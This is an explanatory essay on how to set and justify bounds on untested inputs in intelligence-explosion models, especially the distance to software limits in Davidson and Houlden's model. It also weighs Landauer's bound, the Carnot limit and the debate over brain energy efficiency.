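# How to set and justify bounds on untested parameters in intelligence-explosion models

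## What an intelligence-explosion model is and where the limit on software enters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also beat them at designing machines, and ever better successors would follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) complained that hardly anyone had tried to state the argument formally. Several researchers have since done so. To predict the size of an explosion as well as its speed, a model needs a figure for how far AI can improve before improvement stops, and nobody has measured this.

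### The feedback loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) attributes AI progress to two sources, more computing power and better software. Software here means nearly everything apart from the hardware, including the system's architecture, the training method, the data, and the tools and programs built around a finished model. Human researchers have so far done most of the work on software. If AI systems took over that work, they would create a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, that labour produces better software, and better software makes better AI.

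In a software intelligence explosion, this loop alone accelerates progress while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. Modellers single out this case because chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can set an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once. The early part of the loop already exists. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic that AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people overseeing it only in broad outline.

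A loop need not explode, though. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort, and the outcome depends on whether the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty. Yudkowsky illustrated such a threshold with the first human-made, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. That reaction depended on k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron led to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. Enrico Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration, not as an argument that AI would behave like uranium. He stressed that Fermi understood atoms well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would bring the pile to the threshold, and that we lack comparable knowledge of AI.

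### The starting point and the units

The most important model here comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025. The model starts when a company deploys ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), meaning AI that can do all AI research and development. Systems of very different strength would fit that description, so Davidson and Houlden assume that ASARA replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the research labour by 900.

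The 900 is a stipulation, and it affects everything measured from that starting point. With a weaker ASARA, measurement starts earlier, the explosion begins slowly, and more room for improvement remains. With a much stronger one, a good part of the explosion has already happened before measurement starts.

AI progress can be measured in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A training run with software ten times as efficient therefore counts as ten times the computation. Forecasters count such factors in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten and six OOMs are a factor of a million. The effective compute used to train AI has lately grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat one OOM as a year of AI progress at the recent pace. They attribute half of that progress to better software and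 half to more computation. Their model holds computation constant, so all the progress must come from software, and "three years of progress" in their results means six years of software progress at the recent pace.

### The model, line by line

In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the web forum LessWrong, Davidson described the model as "literally four lines of code". In words and symbols the lines are:

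1. New software level = 2 × old software level
2. New time = old time + current doubling time
3. New doubling time = old doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))
4. New r = old r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings to the ceiling)

The program repeats the four lines, once for each doubling of software. In line 1, software has doubled when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when some other improvement, say in capability, helps research as much as twice the copies would. Line 2 only tracks the date.

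Line 3 describes the dynamics. The returns to software R&D, r, are an empirical quantity, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 2, software doubles twice for each doubling of effort. Because AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles research labour, so progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes as long as the last, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

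The other symbol, p, measures how well research can be divided among parallel workers. If a company doubled its parallel research labour overnight, p is the number of times the pace of progress would double. A p of 0.3 means that doubling the labour raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 1.23. The value of p affects how sharply progress speeds up or slows down, but only r determines whether it accelerates.

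Line 3 follows from a standard equation in the economics of innovation. Write S for the level of software, L for research labour and C for the computation available for experiments:

- dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)
- R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)
- L = dS

In the last of these equations, d is a constant, as are a, b and c, and together they set the initial speed. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort among people working at the same time, β for the increasing difficulty of finding the next improvement, and α for the weight of labour relative to experiments. If C is held constant and L is replaced by dS, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). Doubling S therefore multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λα). Davidson and Houlden define p as λα and r as λα/β, which makes this factor equal to the one in line 3.

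When p is at its median of 0.3, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before if r is 1.2, and about 86% as long if r is 3.6. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes 37% longer than the one before.

### Why the model needs a ceiling

Without line 4, if r stays above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the classic case, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985. If AI researchers need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and they complete infinitely many doublings within four years.

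The same happens with the median inputs of Davidson and Houlden. They assume software doubled every three months before ASARA, and an initial eightfold speed-up cuts that to about 11 days. If each later doubling takes 96.6% as long as the last, the infinite series of doublings finishes in about 11 months. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, did a similar calculation with newer estimates and no initial speed-up. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. They stop the calculation there, but the series would have reached infinity less than two months later.

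Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. The equation no longer describes anything at that point, and a modeller has to decide what takes over before then. One candidate is the time needed to go once round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. He shows that a model with separate steps cannot reach infinity by any date unless this time shrinks towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. (Davidson and Houlden ran a variant in which new systems need time for retraining, and the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed.) But a minimum generation time only limits how fast software improves. Growth could continue at a very fast exponential rate, and the model would still not determine where it ends.

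The model needs a limit on how far software can improve on the given hardware, which Davidson and Houlden call the effective limit. They argue that such a limit must exist, since no program could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. The distance to limits is the factor by which software can still improve between the arrival of ASARA and the effective limit.

In line 4, the distance to the ceiling affects progress from the first doubling. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, chosen so that r reaches zero exactly at the ceiling. There the exponent in line 3 becomes infinite and the next doubling never comes. Progress starts to decelerate long before that, when r falls below 1. With a starting r of 1.2, this happens one sixth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, progress accelerates for a little under two OOMs and decelerates over the remaining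 nine. If the ceiling is further away, r falls more slowly and the acceleration lasts longer. The straight-line decline was chosen for convenience. Davidson and Houlden call it very specific and say it could err in either direction.

### Four inputs and a forecast

A user of the model has to supply four numbers. Davidson and Houlden give each a range:

| Input | Low | Median | High | What stands behind it |
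|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from ASARA | 2 | 8 | 32 | Researchers' estimates and a simple economic model |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Records of past progress, heavily adjusted |
| Distance to limits, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 | A comparison with the brain, then guesses |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Mostly assumption |

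Davidson and Houlden then run a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. All four draws are log-uniform, so every factor of ten within a range is equally likely. (The distance to limits is already measured in OOMs, so they draw it evenly from 6 to 16.) In about 60% of the runs, the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and in about 20% it compresses more than ten. For four months, the shares are about 40% and 10%. Three years of progress is a thousandfold rise in effective compute, and roughly the time between GPT-2, a 2019 language model that produced mostly incoherent text, and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise taking at most one significant figure seriously.

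The endpoints chosen for a range can change the results of such a simulation. A log-uniform range from 0.4 to 3.6 puts 58% of its probability above 1, which is the source of Davidson and Houlden's statement that progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate. They set the range by dividing and multiplying their best guess by three, and using a factor of five would have given a different percentage from the same evidence.

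Five AI researchers estimated the initial speed-up using this definition of ASARA. Their answers to a question about the total imply software progress about 10 times as fast, and their answers about separate sources of gain imply about 28 times. The economic equation above gives 15. These estimates rest on opinions and a formula, but they concern a situation not far from the present one, and companies will be able to check them as automation proceeds.

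Past data can be used to estimate r. Davidson and Houlden start with an estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, which compared the growth of the computer vision research field with the fall in the computation needed to train a system to a given level. They raise it to about 4 to include gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run, then lower it to 1.7 because nobody adds hardware in their scenario. The last adjustment, to 1.2, depends on the unmeasured distance to the limit on software. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 OOMs from its limit, that r declines steadily on the way there, and that some of the decline will have happened before ASARA arrives. If they had assumed 20 OOMs, the same adjustment would have left r at about 1.4.

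Later work has left r uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but the 90% interval for two of them extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. They consider the data weak and want experiments. Experiments are also conceivable for p, for which Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence. A company could vary the size of its research teams and observe the effect.

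### The input without data

No such experiment exists for the distance to limits, because nobody has built a system near the limit. Past progress shows only that the limit is above what software has reached so far. Even a long stall would be little evidence of where the limit is, because, as Ord points out, an explosion can stall at the limits of one type of algorithm, or of its training data, far below what the hardware would allow. Chan and colleagues are certain that r must eventually fall below 1 but uncertain how much progress comes first.

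The two parts of the 6 to 16 OOM range have very different support. The lower part, 2 to 6 OOMs, is the efficiency gap between the training of ASARA and human learning. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) in its first 30 years, and they assume 10^28 for training ASARA, a gap of four OOMs, give or take two. Both figures are uncertain, but the brain's existence shows that learning at that efficiency is possible in at least one kind of physical system.

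The remaining 4 to 10 OOMs are improvement beyond the human brain, which no known system has achieved. Davidson and Houlden multiplied together their guesses for seven kinds of possible improvement and got 4 to 14 OOMs. They lowered the top to 10 because 14 looked extremely high and some gains might have been counted twice. One reader on LessWrong asked why a factor they had put at 3–30 times should not be 300 times, or 3 million. By contrast, Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM in total.

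What justifies putting any range on a quantity that nobody has observed? If evidence from physics, the brain and past progress rules out some values, how much is left to judgement?

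## Define what is being bounded

Evidence can rule out a value only if the value has a definite meaning. "Software can improve by 11 OOMs" has none until the modeller has made five choices:

- the quantity (computation, energy, data or time per unit of ability)
- the direction (more ability from the same resources, or the same ability from fewer)
- the starting system
- what stays constant while the software improves
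- the ceiling (the best that any program could do, or some lower point where progress stalls)

Each choice can change the answer, sometimes by several OOMs, and some published figures differ for no other reason.

### The quantity

An improvement can be large on one measure and zero on another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, mention Flash Attention, a faster way to compute a central step in current language models. It saves time and energy but leaves the number of arithmetic operations unchanged, so it doesn't improve efficiency per FLOP.

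Davidson and Houlden estimate how far training efficiency can improve before it reaches its limits. Training efficiency doubles when training a system to a given ability takes half as much computation. Their four lines of code measure software in a different unit, equivalent copies of the AI. They estimate that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, while software measured in copies has doubled every three, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems.

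At that rate, 11 OOMs of training efficiency (about 37 doublings) would amount to 73 doublings of software. A footnote in the paper instead treats 11 OOMs as 11 years of progress at four doublings a year, which gives 44 doublings. Since r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling, the conversion affects how long progress accelerates, and anyone who uses the 11 OOMs in another model has to choose a conversion.

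### Upward and downward improvement

A company can use a better training method to reach the old level of ability with less computation, which is downward improvement, or to reach a higher level with the same computation, which is upward improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an example of each. The downward example is DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of its training computation. The upward example is gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, which does much better than the company's GPT-3 of 2020 on a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took about the same computation to train.

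The two directions give the same factor only if the new method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Suppose the new method needs 10^19 FLOP to match the old method at 10^20 FLOP, and 10^20 FLOP to match it at 10^22. A company with 10^20 FLOP can then get its old results with 10^19, a downward gain of 10. If it uses the full 10^20 on the new method, it matches the old method at 10^22, an upward gain of 100. In general, if the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method at C, the downward gain is f(C) and the upward gain is f(C′), where C′/f(C′) = C.

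The computation a method saves can grow with scale and with the level of performance required. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, the design on which current language models are based, and small LSTMs, an older design. The Transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation in use in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

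The direction matters much more for a limit. If Davidson and Houlden's median of 11 OOMs were downward room, the compute for training ASARA could eventually shrink from 10^28 FLOP to 10^17, which a human brain performs in under two minutes at their estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 16 OOMs, the brain would need only a thousandth of a second. This is hard to believe because downward room must be finite. As the pocket calculator in their argument for a limit illustrates, the task becomes impossible at some point if ability stays fixed and computation keeps shrinking.

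If the same 11 OOMs are upward room, 10^28 FLOP could produce a system as capable as one that would take 10^39 FLOP with ASARA's training methods. The calculator does not rule this out. Upward room is also finite, since a fixed stock of hardware can run only finitely many different programs, but no useful number follows from this. Davidson and Houlden say they mean upward limits, and that the downward limits could be much smaller.

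Some of Davidson and Houlden's evidence concerns downward gains, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The gap of 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning is a difference in compute at roughly equal ability. Counting it as upward room assumes that the brain's advantage would be at least as large at 10^28 FLOP as it is at 10^24. Davidson and Houlden also mention, as a reason for scepticism about their range, that the largest well-supported historical gain is about two OOMs, for systems at the level of GPT-2. On LessWrong, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that this is a downward gain, where one would expect less room anyway. Davidson agreed that this weakened the case against a high upper bound.

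*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), similarly distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up means reaching an existing capability with less computation, and researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training computation. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how well old methods would have performed with far more computation than they received. Most of the available data are therefore about catch-up, although a model of an intelligence explosion needs estimates of frontier progress.

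### The starting system and what stays constant

A less efficient starting system is further from the limit. Davidson and Houlden start from 10^28 FLOP and get a midpoint of 11 OOMs. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from a system trained with 10^29 FLOP and gets 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12. In a variant of their model that begins with present-day AI, Davidson and Houlden add three OOMs to the whole range, which moves the midpoint to 14. All three estimates assume the same 4 to 10 OOMs of room above the brain, so their midpoints differ because of the starting system, not the assumed limit.

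The choice of reference system also affects measured rates of progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each input, and let training computation grow every year. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

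Davidson and Houlden hold computation constant, but "constant computation" can mean several things. A company with a fixed stock of chips can quadruple the computation in a training run by letting it last four times as long. It can also shift computation from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, matched the gain from a tenfold increase in training computation. Those models also need much more computation for each answer. The whole tenfold gain counts as software progress if only training computation is held fixed, but much of it may not count if the computation used to run the system must stay fixed too.

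Earlier models are another hidden resource. DistilBERT took little compute to train because it could learn from BERT, which already existed. During a software explosion, ASARA would be available to teach its successors, so a modeller may reasonably leave out the compute used to train ASARA. The modeller should not then compare the result with a figure for training from scratch.

### Which ceiling

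Ord lists several places where an intelligence explosion could level off:

- Intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unbalanced game, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- Intelligence per unit of resource. With ideal programs and machines, ability might still depend on the available energy, and the solar system has only one star.
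- The hardware paradigm. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics permits.
- The algorithmic paradigm. The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program for the same computation.
- Training data. Some skills and background knowledge hardly appear in any data that a company could collect during the explosion.
- Earlier stalls. Limitations of the starting AI may end the climb before it reaches any of these ceilings.

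Davidson and Houlden's effective limit covers any possible program. It is higher than the limit of the algorithmic paradigm because one of their guessed gains includes writing knowledge directly into a program instead of having the program learn it. A limit for neural networks alone should exclude such gains.

In their model, nothing else stops progress before that high ceiling, and they acknowledge leaving out the possibility that the current paradigm runs out of improvements soon after ASARA arrives. They disagree with Erdil and Barnett, but both estimates could be right, because Erdil and Barnett's single OOM concerns where progress stalls and the 6 to 16 OOMs concern how good software could ever become. An early stall would be a reason to change how r declines in the model, or to add a second, lower ceiling, but not to change the estimate of the effective limit.

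### Efficiency, ability and the choice of scale

In some recent models, AI does research as well as a person and only its computational efficiency improves, so it supplies more and more researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and says that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the efficiency-only models as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its output per unit of computation, and in his model neither can substitute for the other.

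Davidson and Houlden's unit of equivalent copies includes gains in ability, but they admit that the conversion is speculative. The conversion also assumes that ability will keep rising with effective compute at the recent rate. But Ord argues that much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that in fields without such checks, today's methods might level off even with unlimited computation. Effective compute could then rise by any number of OOMs without improving ability in those fields.

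A quantity can also be unbounded on one scale and bounded on another. Ord gives the example of reliability. Engineers often measure it as the mean time between failures, which has no upper limit, but they could equally use the percentage of tasks done correctly, which can't exceed 100. A system that improves from one error in 100 tasks to one in 10,000 gains two OOMs on the first scale and goes from 99% to 99.99% on the second. If it then stopped making errors altogether, its total gain would be infinitely many OOMs on the first scale and one percentage point on the second. The infinite gain would not be impossible, because it only means that the system does a particular set of tasks perfectly.

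Effective compute is less arbitrary because it refers to physical computation, but it has a similar weakness. An upward gain of 11 OOMs means the old methods would need 10^11 times the computation to do as well. If the old methods level off below that ability, no amount of computation is enough and the factor is infinite. A finite bound in OOMs therefore assumes that the starting system's methods would keep improving with scale, far beyond any tested scale.

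### Separate accounts for software, chips and energy

Software is only one source of effective compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate the room for improvement in software, in chip technology and in chip production separately, using the calculations in Forethought's research note:

| Account | Room for improvement | What improves | Basis of the estimate |
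|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 OOMs | Ability per operation in training | Human learning, plus guesses about what lies beyond it |
| Chip technology | About 6 OOMs, 2 of them within the current paradigm | Operations per joule of energy | Landauer's bound on the energy cost of erasing information |
| Chip production | About 5 OOMs on Earth, 9 more with all the Sun's energy | Energy supplied to AI chips | AI's share of electricity, and the available sunlight |

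Effective compute is the product of software, chip technology and chip production, so their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add up. Software and chip technology together allow about 18 OOMs, chip production on Earth brings the total to 23, and using the rest of the Sun's output brings it to 32. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives about 13 OOMs for software in its summary but 12 in its body.

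The estimates can be added together, but a limit on one source of progress does not bound another. Landauer's bound limits how many operations a chip can perform per joule. It doesn't limit how much a program achieves with each operation, so a program that solves a problem in a tenth of the steps comes no closer to violating it. The fact that chips have only 6 OOMs left is therefore no reason to cut the software estimate from 12 OOMs to 6. The opposite mistake is to use the total of 23 OOMs as the ceiling for a software explosion. Hardware does not change in that scenario, so 11 of the 23 OOMs are unavailable.

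The accounts affect each other. Davidson and colleagues expect that better and more numerous chips would make further software improvements possible. The growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs as computation increases is an example. A software limit therefore applies to a stated amount of computation, and the limit for current hardware may be too low for future hardware.

For Davidson and Houlden's software model, one possible definition of the distance to limits settles all five choices. The first ASARA is trained with 10^28 FLOP. The limit is the best system at AI research that any software could produce with the same amount of training compute, on the same chips and at the same running cost. The distance is the number of factors of ten by which a company would have to increase the first ASARA's training compute, keeping its training methods, to match that system at AI research.

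## Work out what Landauer's bound and the Carnot limit exclude

A modeller can rule out any value that would break a law of physics, whatever anyone expects of future technology. Two laws about heat often come up in arguments over how far AI can improve. Landauer's bound is the least energy a computer must turn into heat to erase one bit of information. The Carnot limit is the largest share of heat that an engine running between two temperatures can turn into work, and a matching limit applies to refrigerators. Few results in physics are more secure, but neither law includes the quantity that a software model needs.

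### The price of erasing a bit

A memory cell that stores one bit has two distinguishable physical states. Erasing the cell puts it in a fixed state, say 0, whichever state it was in before. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states, it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. If the cell was equally likely to be in either state, erasure lowers its entropy from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero.

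The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at absolute temperature T gain Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Putting the two together gives Landauer's bound:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.4 × 10^20 erasures.

Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed the principle in 1961, but no one could test it until 2012, when physicists from Lyon, Augsburg and Kaiserslautern measured the heat released by erasing a single bit. A more precise test in 2014, which used a microscopic particle in a trap as the memory cell, confirmed the predicted value. In 2016 another team flipped a magnetic bit with 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, 44% above the minimum at that temperature. Only infinitely slow erasure can reach that minimum. The extra energy grows in proportion to the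 speed, so a fast computer always uses more than kT ln 2 per bit erased.

### Refrigerators and solar panels

Since the bound is proportional to temperature, it seems that a very cold computer could beat it. At 4 kelvin, roughly the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit costs 3.8 × 10^-23 joules, a 75th of the cost at 300 kelvin. But the heat has to leave the machine, and a refrigerator must pump it out into warmer surroundings. If the refrigerator removes heat Q at temperature T_cold and releases it at T_warm, Carnot's formula for the work W that it consumes is

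W ≥ Q × (T_warm/T_cold − 1)

Adding this work to the original heat gives a total of Q × T_warm/T_cold. When Q is kT_cold ln 2, the cold temperature cancels and the total is kT_warm ln 2. In the example, the refrigerator does at least 74 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes, and the whole system spends 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, the same as a computer running at 300 kelvin. The pseudonymous DaemonicSigil notes in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that the T in the formula is in effect the temperature of the environment. Only a colder environment therefore lowers the minimum energy per bit. A computer that radiated its heat into deep space, at about 3 kelvin, could in principle erase a hundred times as many bits per joule as one on Earth.

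The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T_cold/T_hot. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 kelvin and a solar panel's surroundings are at about 300, which gives a limit of 95%. Ordinary panels turn 20 to 24% of sunlight into electricity, so no future panel can beat them by more than a factor of four or five. The best research cells reach 47.6%, a figure cited by the engineer Jacob Cannell in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), which leaves room for only a factor of two. A forecast that allows a tenfold gain in panel efficiency is therefore wrong. The Carnot limit gives such a tight bound because it is in the same unit as panel efficiency, the share of energy converted.

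### The brain in FLOP per joule

To apply Landauer's bound to AI, a modeller has to convert erasures into FLOP. Davidson did this in the LessWrong discussion of his model, taking the brain to perform 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Forethought explains that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses eight bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to ten erasures per FLOP. Landauer's bound allows 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, so the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 600,000 times the brain's figure, or 6 OOMs.

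Both inputs are uncertain. Reasonable estimates of the brain's computing rate range at least from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Ten erasures per FLOP assumes a circuit that discards almost no intermediate information, but a conventional multiplier uses hundreds or thousands of logic gates, most of which take in two bits and put out one, and higher precision requires even more gates. The table shows how many times more efficient than the brain a computer at Landauer's bound would be, assuming 3.4 × 10^20 erasures per joule and 20 watts throughout.

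| Brain's computing rate | 10 erasures per FLOP | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 70 million | 7 million | 700,000 | 70,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 700,000 | 70,000 | 7,000 | 700 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 7,000 | 700 | 70 | 7 |

Although physicists have measured the underlying law in the laboratory, converting it into these units gives answers from 7 times to 70 million times, a range of seven OOMs.

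Some published figures fall outside even this table. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that the brain can perform 6 × 10^18 operations per second and that each erases 128 bits. Landauer's bound then requires at least 2.37 watts. The paper estimates that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, and concludes that the brain is within a factor of 1.26 of the physical limit. With Davidson's inputs, the same formula gives a minimum of 30 microwatts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit. He pointed out that biological systems sometimes use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

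### Chips now, and chips that erase nothing

Forethought estimated that the chips of early 2025 performed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, a fifth of Davidson's figure for the brain and 6.5 OOMs below his limit. Progress will probably stall long before chips reach that limit. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates the maximum efficiency of CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all current chips. It combines a calculation of the energy lost in a chip's wiring with an account of the main energy costs in a chip designed purely for efficiency. It puts the maximum at 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4-bit precision, roughly 200 times what chips achieved at the time, and aims only for accuracy to an order of magnitude. Any improvement since 2023 reduces the remaining room for gains. The energy efficiency of computers has doubled about every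 2.6 years since 2000, and at that rate it would rise 200-fold in 20 years.

An intelligence explosion that used only the present kind of chip would therefore have a limit more than three orders of magnitude below Davidson's, and a model of it should use the lower number.

It may also be possible to get past the higher limit, because Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done without erasing anything. The computer keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, then runs the computation backwards to clear the record. This takes extra steps and much more memory, but physicists know of no minimum energy for it.

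Reversible computing could save energy long before chips approach Landauer's bound. Switching a transistor in an ordinary chip takes about six orders of magnitude more energy than the bound, according to *RENESIS* (2026). Erasure still matters at that scale because when an ordinary circuit discards a bit, it also discards the energy that represented the bit. A reversible circuit could recover much of that energy. RENESIS is a design program that turns ordinary circuits into reversible ones and calculates, for each circuit, how the energy recovered compares with the overhead of the extra wires, leftover outputs and backward pass.

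Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. In September 2025 the London company Vaire Computing reported that its first test chip had recovered energy in two simple components, an array of capacitors and a shift register. The chip had not yet computed anything with reversible logic gates. The company plans a processor for running AI models in 2027. David Wolpert, who works on the physics of computation, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) that contemporary statistical physicists regard logically reversible computation as a non-starter. If that view is right, 6.5 OOMs is an upper limit for chips on Earth. The limit would no longer hold if Vaire or someone else succeeded, so anyone who uses the figure should say that it applies to irreversible computing.

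### Cannell's argument that little room is left

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a LessWrong post, Cannell argues from Landauer's bound that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. If so, engineers will have used up most of the available improvement by the time they match the brain, and progress after that will be slow. If the brain were instead six OOMs from those limits, hardware could improve by about six OOMs after AI matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might compress those decades of progress into a short time.

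Cannell's estimate of the brain's minimum energy rests on three claims. First, he argues that a switch that uses only kT ln 2 is either infinitely slow or wrong half the time, and that a reliable one needs up to one electronvolt, about 50 times as much. Second, he models a wire as a chain of nanometre-long tiles, each of which uses roughly that much energy to pass on a bit, so the brain's wiring alone needs about a watt. Third, he argues that a synapse (a connection between neurons) multiplies signals by analogue means, which takes about 100,000 charge carriers at 8-bit precision and adds between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. He assumes the brain uses 10 watts, which puts it within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size.

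DaemonicSigil disputed each of these claims. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but the machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. A computer also doesn't have to multiply by analogue means. Digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers requires a minimum energy below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell. Moving a bit takes no energy in principle, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

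The physicist Steven Byrnes argues in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that present chips lose about six OOMs more energy in their wires than the physical minimum. Transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a bit down a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler, and the loss in a wire rises with the square of the voltage. Byrnes lists several ways to reduce this loss, including microscopic voltage converters and mechanical switches. He thinks some of them are sound in principle but very hard to manufacture.

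Another participant, spxtr, tested Cannell's figure for wires against a real product. Cannell had put the minimum at about 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules) per bit per millimetre. When one watt is fed into 100 metres of a certain coaxial cable, 0.906 watts turn into heat. The signal that arrives can still carry about 160 billion bits per second, so the cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. However, a coaxial cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip. Cannell later regretted using the word "fundamental" and described a trade-off in which thin wires use more energy and efficient ones take up more space.

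He also conceded to DaemonicSigil's side that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation", meaning irreversible machines of the kind people know how to build. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had organised a prize contest for checking the argument, was at first sympathetic enough to give a talk on it. By the time of the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he had become much more sceptical and thought the picture of wires as tiles was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's remarks on design trade-offs sensible. That seems fair. Brains have evolved under strong pressure to save energy, as Wolpert also observed, and Cannell may well be right that engineers will struggle to do much better soon. But that would be a forecast about engineering that the laws of thermodynamics do not imply.

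A footnote in Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* excludes the efficiency of the methods people learn for thinking, such as those they use to discover theories of physics or design AI algorithms. For a model of software, this omission matters more than the dispute over watts, because the brain could use the least possible energy for each operation and still perform a thousand times more operations than the task requires.

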